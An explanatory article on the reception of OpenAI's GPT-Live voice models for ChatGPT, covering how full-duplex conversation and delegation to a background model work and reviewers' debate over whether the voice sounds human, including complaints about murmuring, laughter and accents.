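# Reception of GPT-Live and the concern that ChatGPT's voice is hard to tell from a human

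## What GPT-Live is and how it differs from ChatGPT's earlier voices

GPT-Live is OpenAI's family of voice models for ChatGPT. People use it through ChatGPT Voice, the app's feature for spoken conversation. The models can listen and speak at the same time, whereas ChatGPT's earlier voices alternated between the two. OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live worldwide on 8 July 2026. Some reviewers and users reported that talking to it felt like talking to a person, while others found it almost human, oddly accented or irritating. The voice also raises concerns that users will trust it or depend on it too much, and that people will not know whether they are talking to a machine.

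OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced the voice for iPhones, Android phones and the ChatGPT website, with a larger model for paying users and a smaller one for free accounts. OpenAI said more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That count includes people who use Dictation, which only turns speech into text, so presumably fewer have spoken conversations with it. GPT-Live did not yet work with live video or a shared screen, so users had to switch back to an older voice for those. OpenAI also warned that in some languages the voice might have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency.

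GPT-Live reached the ChatGPT desktop app on 23 July. Desktop users can start several tasks by voice and keep talking while software agents carry them out, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026). Android Authority's *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (2026) lists Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise as the plans with access, which left out Free and Go. OpenAI began rolling out updated models, GPT-Live-1.1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, on 15 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

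*OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to retire both older voices on 11 December 2026, with a temporary exception for video and screen sharing. OpenAI told users that voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release and that nearly everyone who talks with ChatGPT now uses the new models. That nearly everyone uses them is weak evidence of preference, since OpenAI made GPT-Live the default. The doubling is more interesting, but OpenAI gave no underlying numbers, and the period also included the desktop launch.

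### From three models to one

The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models, which engineers call a cascade. A speech-to-text model transcribed what the user said, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. This let people speak to the same language models they could already type to, but each stage added delay, and the transcript lost the user's tone. A sincere "great" and a sarcastic one produced the same text. Standard voice, the older of the two modes that OpenAI is about to retire, still transcribes the user's speech before it generates a response.

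Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that took in audio and generated audio directly. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* dates it to the summer of 2024. Replies came faster, and the model could pick up the user's tone and pacing. It still needed a finished stretch of speech, so something else had to mark where the user's turn ended.

In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe a tiny separate model, the turn detector, that listened for the end of the user's speech. The much larger model could begin its answer only after the detector decided the user had finished. The quality of the conversation therefore depended heavily on the detector, because even a clever answer was no help if it came at the wrong moment.

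GPT-Live takes the turn detector out of the audio path. Audio flows into and out of the voice model without a break, which telecom engineers call full-duplex. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety tests, defines the term as listening and responding continuously instead of waiting for a clearly defined turn to end. OpenAI brought this kind of system to a mass audience, but others had built one earlier. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points to Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai introduced in 2024, and to PersonaPlex, which Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026.

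### One pause, three systems

Suppose a user says "Give me a recipe for lentil soup", stops for one second to think, and then adds "without garlic".

A silence-based detector ends the user's turn after a set length of silence. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers who build on the company's turn-based models, gives an example configuration that sets this to 500 milliseconds. ChatGPT's own setting may have been different. With the example setting, if the user pauses for a second after "soup", the detector reports a finished turn halfway through the pause, and the model starts working on an answer in which the soup may well contain garlic. When the user speaks again to correct this, the model may already be talking over them or, if it is slower, still preparing the wrong answer.

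In a cascade, the same mistake takes longer to become apparent. The speech-to-text model transcribes "Give me a recipe for lentil soup", which is a complete request. The user's pitch may have stayed high on "soup", as it often does when a speaker has more to say, but the transcript doesn't record pitch. The language model writes a recipe, and by the time the text-to-speech model starts to read it aloud, the user may well have already asked for no garlic.

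Lengthening the timer to a second and a half would allow for the user's pause, but it would also delay every reply by at least that long, plus the model's own working time. The detector would have to wait a second and a half after "garlic" too, and even after a plain "yes". No setting avoids this problem, because a silence in the middle of a sentence is identical to one at the end until the speaker either goes on or doesn't. Uberti and Malkani note that human speakers hand over to each other in a fraction of a second. A timer that short would cut off anyone who stops for a full second to think.

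OpenAI offers developers a semantic detector, which helps somewhat by estimating from the user's words how likely they are to have finished. It waits longer after a trailing "ummm" and need not wait at all after a definite statement. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical reference that this can make conversation more natural but add delay. The detector would probably still fail on the lentil soup request, because "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" is a complete sentence.

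In GPT-Live, the voice model itself decides what to do when the user pauses. According to OpenAI, it chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. If the user pauses after "soup", the model can stay quiet or make a small listening sound. Once the user has said "without garlic", it can answer instead of waiting for a timer to run out. If it starts describing the soup too early, it can still hear the user say "without" and stop. However, OpenAI warns in *Prompting GPT-Live*, its guide to the developer version, that the model may keep speaking briefly after an interruption.

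Long pauses can still cause interruptions, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, and may trigger a response even when the user has asked the voice to wait. Some judgement about whether the user has finished must therefore still take place, so The Batch's article goes a little too far in arguing that full-duplex makes this guess redundant. The judgement now happens inside a large model that can use the user's words and tone, and can revise it a moment later.

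In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the announcement of the developer version, the language-teaching company Speak reports almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems. People pause a lot when searching for a word in a foreign language, which is close to the worst case for a silence timer, so ordinary conversation may show a smaller gain. The figure is also an early result from a customer, published in the vendor's own announcement. Still, the size and direction of the change fit the mechanism. OpenAI also reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of its previous voice models for developers, on Full Duplex Bench, a benchmark for systems of this kind.

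### Keeping the audio on time

A turn-based system could tolerate some variation in when chunks of audio arrived, but in a continuous conversation a late chunk causes an audible gap. Uberti and Malkani describe six months of work on this problem. They gave audio its own fast route between the user's device and the voice model, and moved searches and other slow jobs to a separate route, so that a slow search delays only its own result. Their team also rewrote the software that handles the audio stream. Audio delivery at the new system's 95th percentile, which is close to its worst, is now as smooth as it was at the old system's median.

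Calls also start faster. Before any audio can flow, the user's device and OpenAI's servers have to exchange set-up messages, and the engineers cut this from six network round trips to one. A model can hold only a limited amount of conversation at once. When a long call approaches that limit, the system condenses the history, loads it into a second copy of the model while the first keeps talking, and then switches to the second copy.

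Uberti and Malkani say that GPT-Live achieves the "sub-second responsiveness" people expect of conversation, but they give no average or distribution for the delay between the end of a question and the start of the answer. It is therefore hard to say how close GPT-Live comes to the fraction of a second people take to answer each other.

### Backchannels

People listening to a long story usually say "mhmm" or "yeah" to encourage the speaker to continue, without taking a turn themselves. Linguists call these sounds backchannels. A strictly turn-based voice cannot produce them at the right moment because it stays silent until the user's turn is over, but GPT-Live can produce them while the user is still talking.

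When a user murmurs "mhmm" while the voice is explaining something, the voice should keep talking. A system that treats any incoming speech as an interruption will stop. In one sample instruction for the developer version, OpenAI specifies that a brief "mm-hmm" from the user means "keep going, not a new turn".

Developers set the frequency of backchannels with a written instruction. OpenAI's examples range from none to "very frequent", and its sample prompt for an encouraging fitness coach specifies roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. The sounds are therefore a matter of style, and developers can increase them or turn them off without changing how well the model follows the speaker. The voice may also begin an answer with "got it", which OpenAI advises developers to adjust separately.

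Backchannels also complicate the transcript. ChatGPT displays a conversation as a list of messages, and parts of its safety and analytics systems are designed for that format, so a server has to divide overlapping speech into turns. It uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it is, and treats the newest message as provisional until that is clear. An "mm hmm" from the assistant in the middle of the user's sentence may not get its own message, so the transcript is tidier than the conversation was.

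### Delegation

GPT-Live has to respond within a fraction of a second, which leaves it little time to reason, so it passes harder questions to a second model. OpenAI calls this delegation. According to the company's developer guide, GPT-Live listens, speaks and determines when to delegate, while the background model reasons, uses tools and returns results. At launch, the background model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest frontier model.

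In an invented example, a user asks whether any ferry still runs to the island after six this evening. The voice model has no timetable, so it sends a request to GPT-5.5 and says something like "Let me check". GPT-5.5 receives the context of the conversation and starts a web search. Meanwhile, the user mentions that they are taking a bicycle, and that the last time they took one on a boat it fell over. The voice model murmurs in response, then asks how far they plan to ride on the island, which requires no search. GPT-5.5 sends back a short result giving the last sailing as 7:15, and the voice model puts this into its own words ("There's one more at quarter past seven, so you've got time"). If the user then asks whether the boat takes bicycles, the voice model sends a second request.

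Much of the speed comes from preparing the background model before the first hard question. When a voice session starts, the server also opens a session with the background model and loads the conversation into it. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model's small talk cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response, and they adjusted how long the background model reasons and how much it writes to get useful results sooner.

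The voice and the background work run as separate processes, so what the voice says may not match what the work is doing. OpenAI warns developers that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any background work has begun. It also notes that interrupting the voice leaves the background work running, so a user who says "stop" may silence the speech without cancelling the task. A human assistant who said "I'm checking" would normally have started the job, and would normally drop it when told to stop. These warnings concern the developer version, where an outside company's software sits between the two models, and ChatGPT may handle such cases more smoothly.

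Delegation made a large difference to what the voice can answer. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting correctly answered 75.2% of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. Nearly all of that gain must come from the search and reasoning behind the voice. Delegation also lets OpenAI improve the answers without changing the voice. From 9 September, ChatGPT Voice could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra instead, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

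### Sound, timing and content

People who call a voice "human" can mean at least three things. They may mean how it sounds in a recording of a single sentence, including its timbre, accent, intonation and breaths. They may mean its timing in conversation, including how soon it replies, whether it lets the user think, and whether it stops when the user interrupts. Or they may mean what it says, and whether the words are apt, well informed and like something a person would say.

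A voice's sound, its timing and the substance of what it says can vary independently. An audiobook sounds like a person but has no conversational timing. Someone who has lost their voice and types into a speech synthesiser says human things in an audibly artificial voice, after long delays. OpenAI's developer tools separate these qualities in a similar way, and the prompting guide advises, "Describe sound and behavior separately." A developer picks or designs a voice for the sound, writes policies on backchannels and interruptions for the timing, and leaves most of the substance to the background model.

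These categories overlap. A laugh has to come at the right moment and also sound like a laugh, and an "mhmm" with the wrong intonation could seem bored or sarcastic. Some of the content is the voice model's own small talk, and some is the background model's findings, which the voice model puts into its own words. A voice might sound natural when chatting about a bicycle but stiff when reading out a timetable.

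At launch, OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices, replaced turn-taking with full-duplex, and brought in GPT-5.5 where the previous mode had relied on what Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, calls a "GPT-4o era model". A user who switched over in July and found the result more human could have been responding to any or all of these changes. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* reported that OpenAI attributed the effect to timing, saying conversations feel more human because users can interrupt naturally and pause without the model cutting them off.

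Somebody who hears a five-second clip can judge little besides the sound, while somebody ten minutes into a call has encountered all three. A voice could pass for a person in the clip, but a caller might notice it is artificial when it answers at the wrong moment. A slightly artificial accent could also stand out in the clip but go unnoticed in the call because the voice's timing holds the caller's attention so well.

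## The view that ChatGPT now sounds like a person

Several people who tried GPT-Live, or heard OpenAI demonstrate it, found it much closer to human conversation than ChatGPT's earlier voices. Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* gives the fullest account. Its writer prefers typing and had given the new voice little thought before having a few long conversations with it. The writer was most impressed by how soon the thought of talking to an AI faded.

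The writer's reasons are nearly all about timing. The voice no longer cut in mid-sentence, and the writer could jump back in without waiting for it to finish. During longer questions, GPT-Live almost seemed to anticipate what the writer would say next. That might count as praise for content, although a well-timed reply could give the same impression. Raising the intelligence setting to Medium or High added "a split second or two", which did not spoil the flow. Only paid plans have those settings, so the writer was presumably using GPT-Live-1 rather than the smaller free model. The writer doesn't mention the voice's timbre or accent.

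The Engadget review is good evidence that GPT-Live rarely reminded one user that it was artificial, and it claims no more than that. A user can forget that a voice is artificial without mistaking it for a person, just as someone absorbed in a radio play stops thinking about the studio but still knows that the storm is a sound effect.

### What other reviewers noticed

The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human* compares GPT-Live with a voice its writer knew well, having set an iPhone button to open Advanced Voice Mode and used it throughout the day. The old voice was helpful but had "quirks that made it obvious you were talking to AI". One was an unnatural thinking sound while the model worked, which forced the user to stop and wait. At OpenAI's press demo, by contrast, GPT-Live translated into Hindi while the presenter was still speaking. The complaint was partly about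 the sound but mainly about the pause, so this is again praise for timing. The newsletter also calls the new voice "so human-like" while raising the concern that people will believe its errors more readily.

The comparison is a little unfair, because users had months to notice the old voice's quirks in daily use, whereas OpenAI chose what GPT-Live would do in the demo.

Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, also heard the voice in an OpenAI demo. In *I’ve heard ChatGPT’s new voice mode that’s rolling out today* (2026), he found it "much more natural" than its predecessor and named two faults that the new model addresses. The old voice was less intelligent than ChatGPT's text version, and it interrupted too much, often when a user paused to think. In the demo, an OpenAI employee told the new voice to stay silent until he said "Hey Chat", and it did.

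The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tested the model the longest, with preview access for a few weeks. Willison (2026) called it "very impressive", despite an early bug, and once talked to it for an hour while walking the dog. He had mostly given up on the old voice because its ageing model made it a poor brainstorming partner, so his praise is mainly for the content of the new model's replies. He did not say that the new voice sounds like a person, though the hour-long conversation suggests that it did not keep interrupting him.

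Other early users praised the voice as useful. In TechRadar's *I've spent hours with ChatGPT's new voice mode and am already impressed*, David Nield recommends things to try. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's new voice mode to translate the World Cup*, Amanda Caswell describes using the voice to translate football live and planning to do so for every remaining match. One of Caswell's five suggested uses is a "don't interrupt me" brain dump, which depends entirely on timing.

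Yelp reports that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences, in a customer statement included in OpenAI's announcement of the developer version. OpenAI selected the statement, but the callers' behaviour is interesting evidence because they are not trying to review anything. This doesn't show that they take the voice for a human. People often shorten their sentences for a machine that might cut them off, and these callers may have found that they can finish with this one.

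Most of the specific praise therefore concerns timing, followed by content. None of these reviewers based their view on how the voice sounds, even though OpenAI had remastered all nine voices. "It talks with me like a person" would describe their view better than "it sounds like a person". OpenAI may have influenced this emphasis, since it presented better handling of interruptions and pauses as the main improvement, and both Barlow and The Deep View's writer had seen its demo.

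### Headlines from the announcement

Much of the coverage that seems to support this view repeats OpenAI's own description. OpenAI announced that GPT-Live makes talking with AI feel "much more like" a real conversation. MacRumors' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation* (2026) attributes the comparison with a real person to the company. It also predicts, from a description of the product, that talking with ChatGPT "should now" feel more like a real conversation.

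Other outlets were less careful. Torres (2026) opens by describing models "aimed at" making conversations feel more like chatting with a real person, but the headline, *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Voice That Talks Like a Person*, presents that aim as achieved. Kanchwala (2026) also put the comparison in the headline of a launch report, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Live, A New Model That Brings Human-Like Voice Conversations*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Voice Model Thinks, Reasons, Responds Like A Human* (2026) makes the broadest claim, since thinking and reasoning concern the content of the responses as well as their sound. MediaPost, which covers advertising, was interested in OpenAI's launch video, in which three mature women help pitch the voice to an older audience.

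The most enthusiastic launch report may be *ChatGPT语音大升级，奥特曼：既神奇也真实* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) wrote that ChatGPT's voice had thoroughly "come alive" (活). At the end, ifanr imagined GPT-Live murmuring "mm, I'm listening" in the user's ear, and suggested that people may need a patient, understanding "person" more than an all-powerful god. Most of the qualities it praised again concern timing, such as making small listening sounds and waiting when a user gets stuck. The article explains OpenAI's announcement at length but does not describe its writer having a conversation with the voice.

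Its headline also includes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's verdict at launch, which translates as "both magical and real". Altman was promoting his own product, and "real" could mean that the voice is lifelike or only that the technology now exists.

### The word "indistinguishable"

No reviewer appears to have called GPT-Live indistinguishable from a person, at least in English or German. Engadget's account of forgetting is about the strongest claim from someone who used it. The aggregator AInauten News lists ZDNET's headline as *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human* (2026).

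The word "indistinguishable" does appear in coverage of an older ChatGPT voice, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024, two years before GPT-Live existed. Nordot's *'Hey ChatGPT'*, a report on the demonstration from the German news agency dpa, refers to an AI that is "barely indistinguishable from a human being", presumably a slip for "barely distinguishable". It says that such an AI had so far been science fiction, and that technology now "appears to have taken a leap".

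In June 2025, PhoneArena went nearly as far, calling ChatGPT's new voice "so real it might fool your mom" in the web address of an article by its news writer Petrova. The article doesn't describe any test of that claim. Petrova concluded more mildly that the update should remove the feeling of talking to "a strange robotic creature".

The boldest wording thus described the older voices, which GPT-Live's reviewers considered clearly worse. Either reviewers had become more cautious by 2026, or a strong headline is a poor guide to how good a voice is.

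### The same praise in 2024 and 2025

This is the main objection to relying on the 2026 reviews. Reporters had already found ChatGPT's voice strikingly human, twice.

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated the voice that became Advanced Voice Mode. Turner's *OpenAI unveils huge upgrade to ChatGPT that makes it more eerily human than ever*, in Live Science, warned that its "convincing emotional mimicry" might suit scam phone calls. Altman wrote on the day of the demonstration that the new mode "feels like AI from the movies", according to *Chatgpt voice mode gpt4o upgrades*, a copy of a report from The Verge. Two years later, Mangalam (2026) made almost the same comparison about GPT-Live in a Digital Trends article, *ChatGPT Live could make talking to AI feel straight out of the movies*.

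Altman later went further about the earlier voice, in remarks that Windows Central reported. He said he still tended to say "please" to ChatGPT in text, but that Voice Mode had disrupted his usual manners: "I was so convinced, like, Argh, it might be a real person." He knew he was talking to an AI, and described the effect as obviously "just hacking some circuit in my brain".

In June 2025, OpenAI updated the intonation of Advanced Voice Mode for paying users. Windows Report's *ChatGPT’s Voice Just Got a Major Upgrade*, whose headline added "and It's Spooky How Human It Sounds", compared the change to going from a monotone audiobook to a friend telling a story. Caswell, who later tested GPT-Live on football, wrote in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Voice just got a huge upgrade* that talking to an AI might soon feel "as natural as chatting with a friend".

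These four or five reports are not fully independent, because the outlets worked from the same product note. Windows Report, Tom's Guide and Petrova all praised the voice's cadence and its ability to convey empathy or sarcasm, which were the improvements OpenAI had listed.

In 2024, 2025 and again in 2026, reporters described something close to a change from sounding like a machine to sounding like a person, which can happen only once. They were probably judging the voice more by its improvement over the last version, which they remembered well, than by how far it still was from a human speaker. Their comments on interruptions fit this explanation. In 2025, both Windows Report and Tom's Guide mentioned that earlier updates had improved how the voice handled interruptions. A year later, reviewers treated them as one of the old voice's most obvious faults.

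Barlow's two articles make a better comparison because they have the same author. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its Advanced Voice Mode*, Barlow tried the 2025 update, asked it to be sarcastic, and found it much more emotionally expressive than Google's Gemini Live. But Barlow did not think it had reached the level "where it could fool anybody that it was an actual human", because of occasional "computer-like oddities". In 2026 Barlow found GPT-Live much more natural still, but did not say whether it could fool anybody. This is decent evidence of progress between the two versions, though it doesn't show how far that progress went.

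### The giveaway that full-duplex removed

A good reply to the objection is that all the versions reporters praised in 2024 and 2025 took turns, and GPT-Live does not. Better intonation could not hide the mistimed replies that Uberti and Malkani blame on the old turn detector. Even a voice that delivered sarcasm well could still be recognized as a machine when it started replying while the user had only paused to think.

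The details of the praise changed accordingly. In 2025 reporters wrote about the sound of the voice, such as its intonation, cadence and emotion. In 2026 they wrote mostly about being able to pause and interrupt. This change suggests that they were not just repeating old compliments, though the evidence is weaker because OpenAI had advertised those particular improvements each time. Still, it is easier to check whether a voice talks over a user's pause than whether it is "spooky", and Engadget's writer did notice the difference in use.

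In 2024, Altman wrote of "human-level response times", and Windows Report repeated OpenAI's figures for Advanced Voice Mode, which were as little as 232 milliseconds and 320 on average. These figures do not show that OpenAI had already solved timing, because a quick reply to somebody who has only paused is an interruption. They are also hard to reconcile with the half-second silence timer in OpenAI's example for developers. Either the 320 milliseconds excluded that wait, or ChatGPT used a different method or a much shorter timer.

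Altman felt he might be talking to a real person while using a turn-based voice, which is a harder problem for the reply because the giveaway did not prevent the impression, at least for him. Full-duplex may matter more for how long the impression lasts. A turn-based voice could be convincing for a minute and then spoil the effect at the next long pause, while GPT-Live might get through many such pauses without the user noticing. Engadget's long conversations and Willison's hour with the dog fit this idea, but they are only two cases. Both also involved the launch models, which OpenAI has since updated, so ChatGPT Voice may sound somewhat different today.

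## The view that it still does not sound natural in every case

Because GPT-Live is full-duplex, it can make small sounds while the user is still talking. Some reviewers welcomed these sounds, but some of the earliest complaints were about them.

### Constant murmuring

The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) published *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* (roughly, "OpenAI's new voice model has started by annoying its users") on the morning of 9 July, Beijing time, hours after the launch. It reported that some users saw great potential in the update, especially for coding by voice, but many others found the frequent responses off-putting. They presumably meant the little "mm" and "oh" sounds that the voice makes while it listens. The news site 36Kr also carried the article.

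These were very early reactions. OpenAI had presented GPT-Live in a livestream during the Beijing night, and 钛媒体 expected the feature to launch that day. Some of the people complaining may therefore have heard only the demonstration, and demonstrations tend to include a lot of whatever feature is new. The article's writer rather liked the idea, comparing the sounds to those friends make during a long phone call and suggesting that an "mm-hm" could matter more than a complete answer. The subheading still included a warning that a voice assistant has to learn to shut up.

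The Verge's *ChatGPT’s upgraded voice mode is better at shutting up* made the same point as a compliment. Reporting on OpenAI's press briefing, it described a model designed to interrupt less and to wait when the user pauses. The two reports are compatible, because a voice can wait to answer until the user has finished and still murmur throughout the question. The Verge was describing the answers, while the users in Beijing's morning news were annoyed by the murmurs.

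By August, Engadget's reviewer was hearing only an occasional "mhmm" or "yeah", and thought it resembled what a person might do. OpenAI may have made the sounds less frequent, or the reviewer may have been more tolerant of them. OpenAI's release notes from July to October mention no change to how often the voice makes these sounds, though the company could have changed this without announcing it.

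### The laugh

During Simon Willison's weeks of preview access, the model kept interrupting him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes. After looking back through his transcripts, he thought the trigger was a series of questions about where owls go before dusk, including "The owls exist, right? Are they hiding in holes?" He found the laughter "rude and condescending".

The model's mistake is understandable because "The owls exist, right?" sounds a bit like a joke, and a friend might also have laughed. But a friend would probably have known whether Willison was joking, and would have noticed if he disliked the laugh.

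Willison reported the problem to OpenAI. As far as he could tell, the company made some tweaks, and by launch day the laugh was "less likely to happen", though he did not say it was gone. He called the bug "pretty obscure", so most users may never have encountered it. There were probably other bugs, since TechRadar noted that OpenAI acknowledged a number of early ones at launch.

Full-duplex removed one sign that the voice is not human, but it also lets the voice chuckle along while the user is speaking, which is another sign. The old turn-based voice could not do this.

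### Why a bad "mhmm" can be worse than silence

A silent listener could be following, thinking or distracted, but on the phone most speakers will assume for quite a while that the listener is following. An "mhmm" signals that the listener has understood what the speaker just said, so it has to come just after something that could be understood. If it comes halfway through a surname, it gives the speaker a reason to think that nobody is following, which silence would not have done.

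If a listener murmurs every few seconds regardless of what the speaker says, the speaker can no longer learn anything from the murmurs. The listener can also seem impatient, since people use a quick "yeah, yeah" to hurry each other up.

More frequent listening sounds also mean more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one sound in twenty comes at the wrong moment. A voice that makes one a minute will mistime one about every twenty minutes, and many calls will end before then. At ten a minute, the user will hear a mistake about every two minutes. At the rate in OpenAI's sample prompt for a fitness coach, the user would hear about one a minute. A voice that makes no listening sounds avoids these mistakes entirely, so a model must time the sounds very well before making more of them helps.

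A laugh is even riskier because it expresses a judgement about what the speaker said. People forgive a listener who seems distracted more easily than one who seems to be laughing at them.

In a post titled *Feature Request* on OpenAI's community forum, a user of the older Advanced Voice Mode described how it feels when the voice interrupts. The user's "social brain" concluded that "this person has no social awareness" and wondered whether the person was even listening. The user knew that the "person" was software, and speculated about how it worked, but still reacted as if somebody had been rude.

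A misplaced sound may at first make the voice seem like a rude person rather than a machine. Repeated misplaced sounds probably reveal that it is a machine, because even a tactless friend eventually notices the other person's irritation and stops. OpenAI has addressed one kind of repetition. Since the update of 15 October, the voice has used a wider range of short phrases to tell users that it is searching, according to OpenAI's release notes.

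Developers can write a standing instruction about the murmuring, but users who dislike it have less control. ChatGPT's preset personalities do not apply to GPT-Live, and OpenAI's help page suggests asking for a different tone, pace or response style during a conversation. A user could presumably ask the voice to stop saying "mhmm", but might have to ask again on the next call.

### Other people in the room

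In late October, OpenAI's help page listed background noise and other people's voices, along with long pauses, as remaining causes of interruptions. OpenAI designed GPT-Live mainly for one-on-one conversation, and when several people are present, it may respond to something they said to each other.

Suppose two people are cooking and one asks ChatGPT how long to roast a squash. The other then asks the first whether there is any cumin left. ChatGPT may respond with an opinion about cumin, even though the question wasn't meant for it. A human friend on speakerphone would also have some difficulty telling who was being asked, but could work out a good deal from the tone of the question, or say "Sorry, was that for me?"

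OpenAI suggests using headphones, moving to a quieter room, raising the device volume, or turning on the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting. These may well work, but in each case the user has to make the conversation easier for the model. A reviewer who talks to the voice alone at a desk would rarely run into this problem, so reviews may make the voice seem better at timing than it is in a busy kitchen.

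### What "almost" leaves out

ZDNET's tester concluded in the headline that the upgraded voice "almost felt human". The aggregator AInauten News summarised the test twice. In one summary, ChatGPT sounded almost human "in moments" because of shorter pauses, smoother turn-taking and small listening cues. In the other, it had better timing and follow-ups but "remains recognizably synthetic and polished". That last phrase may be the aggregator's own wording, so it is weaker evidence than the headline.

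The list of things that made the voice feel natural includes the listening cues, but other users had found them grating on launch day. People evidently disagree about them, so OpenAI could not please everyone with a better default.

The voice may seem "polished" because it lacks the mistakes of unplanned speech. People speaking without preparation restart sentences, lose their thread and choose words they then regret. A voice that finishes every sentence neatly can sound like someone reading aloud, however good the audio is. If that is what made ChatGPT recognizable as an AI, a more realistic timbre would not help much, and adding deliberate stumbles might make the voice sound less natural.

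Users had already complained that ChatGPT's attempts to sound human were overdone. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, from September 2025, quotes someone who found Advanced Voice Mode over-acted, sometimes like "a melodramatic stage actor". This user had spent over a year with Cove, a standard voice they liked for being calm and neutral. "The harder it tries to sound human, the more I notice it isn't", they wrote. The remark is about the previous system, so it isn't direct evidence against GPT-Live. But GPT-Live imitates human speech in more ways, including laughter and murmurs, and Willison's owls show that these can backfire too.

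The general expectation had not changed much by the autumn. Engadget introduced its comparison of the voice with Google's rival, *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice* (Wankhede, 2026), by remarking that "It's hard to hold a conversation with a robot", though it granted that both assistants spoke more naturally than before.

### Accents

Most of the reviews that praised GPT-Live were by people speaking English to it. OpenAI warned of non-native accents and gaps in fluency in other languages, explaining that it had optimised the model for "some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT". Its launch announcement did not list those languages.

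The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk tested GPT-Live in Cantonese in late July and found it less accented than before, but did not consider its accent authentically Hong Kong. According to *ChatGPT Voice 廣東話實測* (2026), ChatGPT's earlier Cantonese often sounded like an outsider's because of its tones, word choice and pauses. Some users compared it to the "譚仔姐姐", waitresses at a Hong Kong noodle chain who are known for their accented Cantonese.

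Because these faults include pauses and word choice, a voice could lose its foreign accent and still seem foreign. Tones are especially important in Cantonese, where changing the tone of a syllable can turn it into a different word.

In an exchange on X, two Japanese users disagreed about how the voice sounds in Japanese. One heard almost nothing odd, while the other heard a slight Korean accent. They may have been listening to different voices or different models, since free accounts get a smaller model, or one of them may have had a sharper ear. Two people are far too few to tell how good the Japanese is, but their disagreement is a reason to be careful with any single reviewer's verdict on an accent.

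In both cases, the listeners compared the voice to people, whether speakers of Japanese with a Korean accent or waitresses in a noodle shop. An imperfect accent therefore shows that the voice is not a native speaker, but not that it is a machine. A caller who did not know about ChatGPT might conclude that they were talking to a fluent foreigner. The combination of accent and fluency could still seem odd, because few people who speak a language with an outsider's accent can discuss tax law in it without hesitating.

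OpenAI has done more about accents than about any other complaint. Its October update, GPT-Live-1.1, brought "more natural accents across languages", according to the release notes, along with new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. The help page also lists two for Brazil, Viola and Rio. Voices made for a particular language are a plausible remedy, since the original nine have to serve every language. But the release notes include no measurements, and the Cantonese test came before the update. The help page lists no additional voice for Cantonese, so speakers in Hong Kong have to rely on the general improvement in accents.

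### Users who want the old voices back

In November, the complaints were about OpenAI's plan to retire the Standard and Advanced voices. OpenAI had tried to remove Standard voice in 2025 but kept it after users objected. This time, "a small but vocal section" of users protested on Reddit and X, Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*.

The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) gives their reasons in most detail. Its organiser, a business owner who pays for ChatGPT Pro, founded a Reddit community of more than 1,100 people devoted to Standard voice. Supporters value its "natural, consistent conversational pacing" and its clear turn-taking "without unwanted interruptions". They also want the nine voices to keep their original character. GPT-Live offers voices under the same nine names, but OpenAI remastered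 them.

When the petitioners call Standard voice natural, they seem to mean that its pacing is comfortable and predictable, although OpenAI itself described its responses as slow and stilted. Standard voice never murmurs or laughs while the user is speaking, and some people evidently find it easier to talk to than a closer imitation of a person. A user can therefore reject GPT-Live without thinking that it sounds like a machine.

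The petition may understate how much attachment to a familiar voice matters to these users, because the organiser asks supporters not to describe ChatGPT as a romantic partner or their only companion, and to write about functions such as pacing and turn-taking instead. The Reddit group is tiny compared with ChatGPT's whole voice audience, though not everyone who agrees with it will have joined.

McNeal reported that OpenAI plans to bring features of the older voices to GPT-Live. Predictable turn-taking will be hard to carry over because it came from a design that could do nothing else while the user spoke. Asking GPT-Live to wait is not a reliable substitute. The forum user who complained about rude interruptions demanded the return of a simpler solution, an earlier ChatGPT feature that let users hold a finger on the screen until they wanted a reply. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-Live describe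 a mute control but not this feature.

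## How the free and paid versions differ

Two people who disagree about GPT-Live may have been talking to different models. At launch, Go, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-Live-1, while free accounts got GPT-Live-1 mini. Both are full-duplex. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that OpenAI has not published the size of either model. But "mini" usually means a model that is cheaper to run and less capable.

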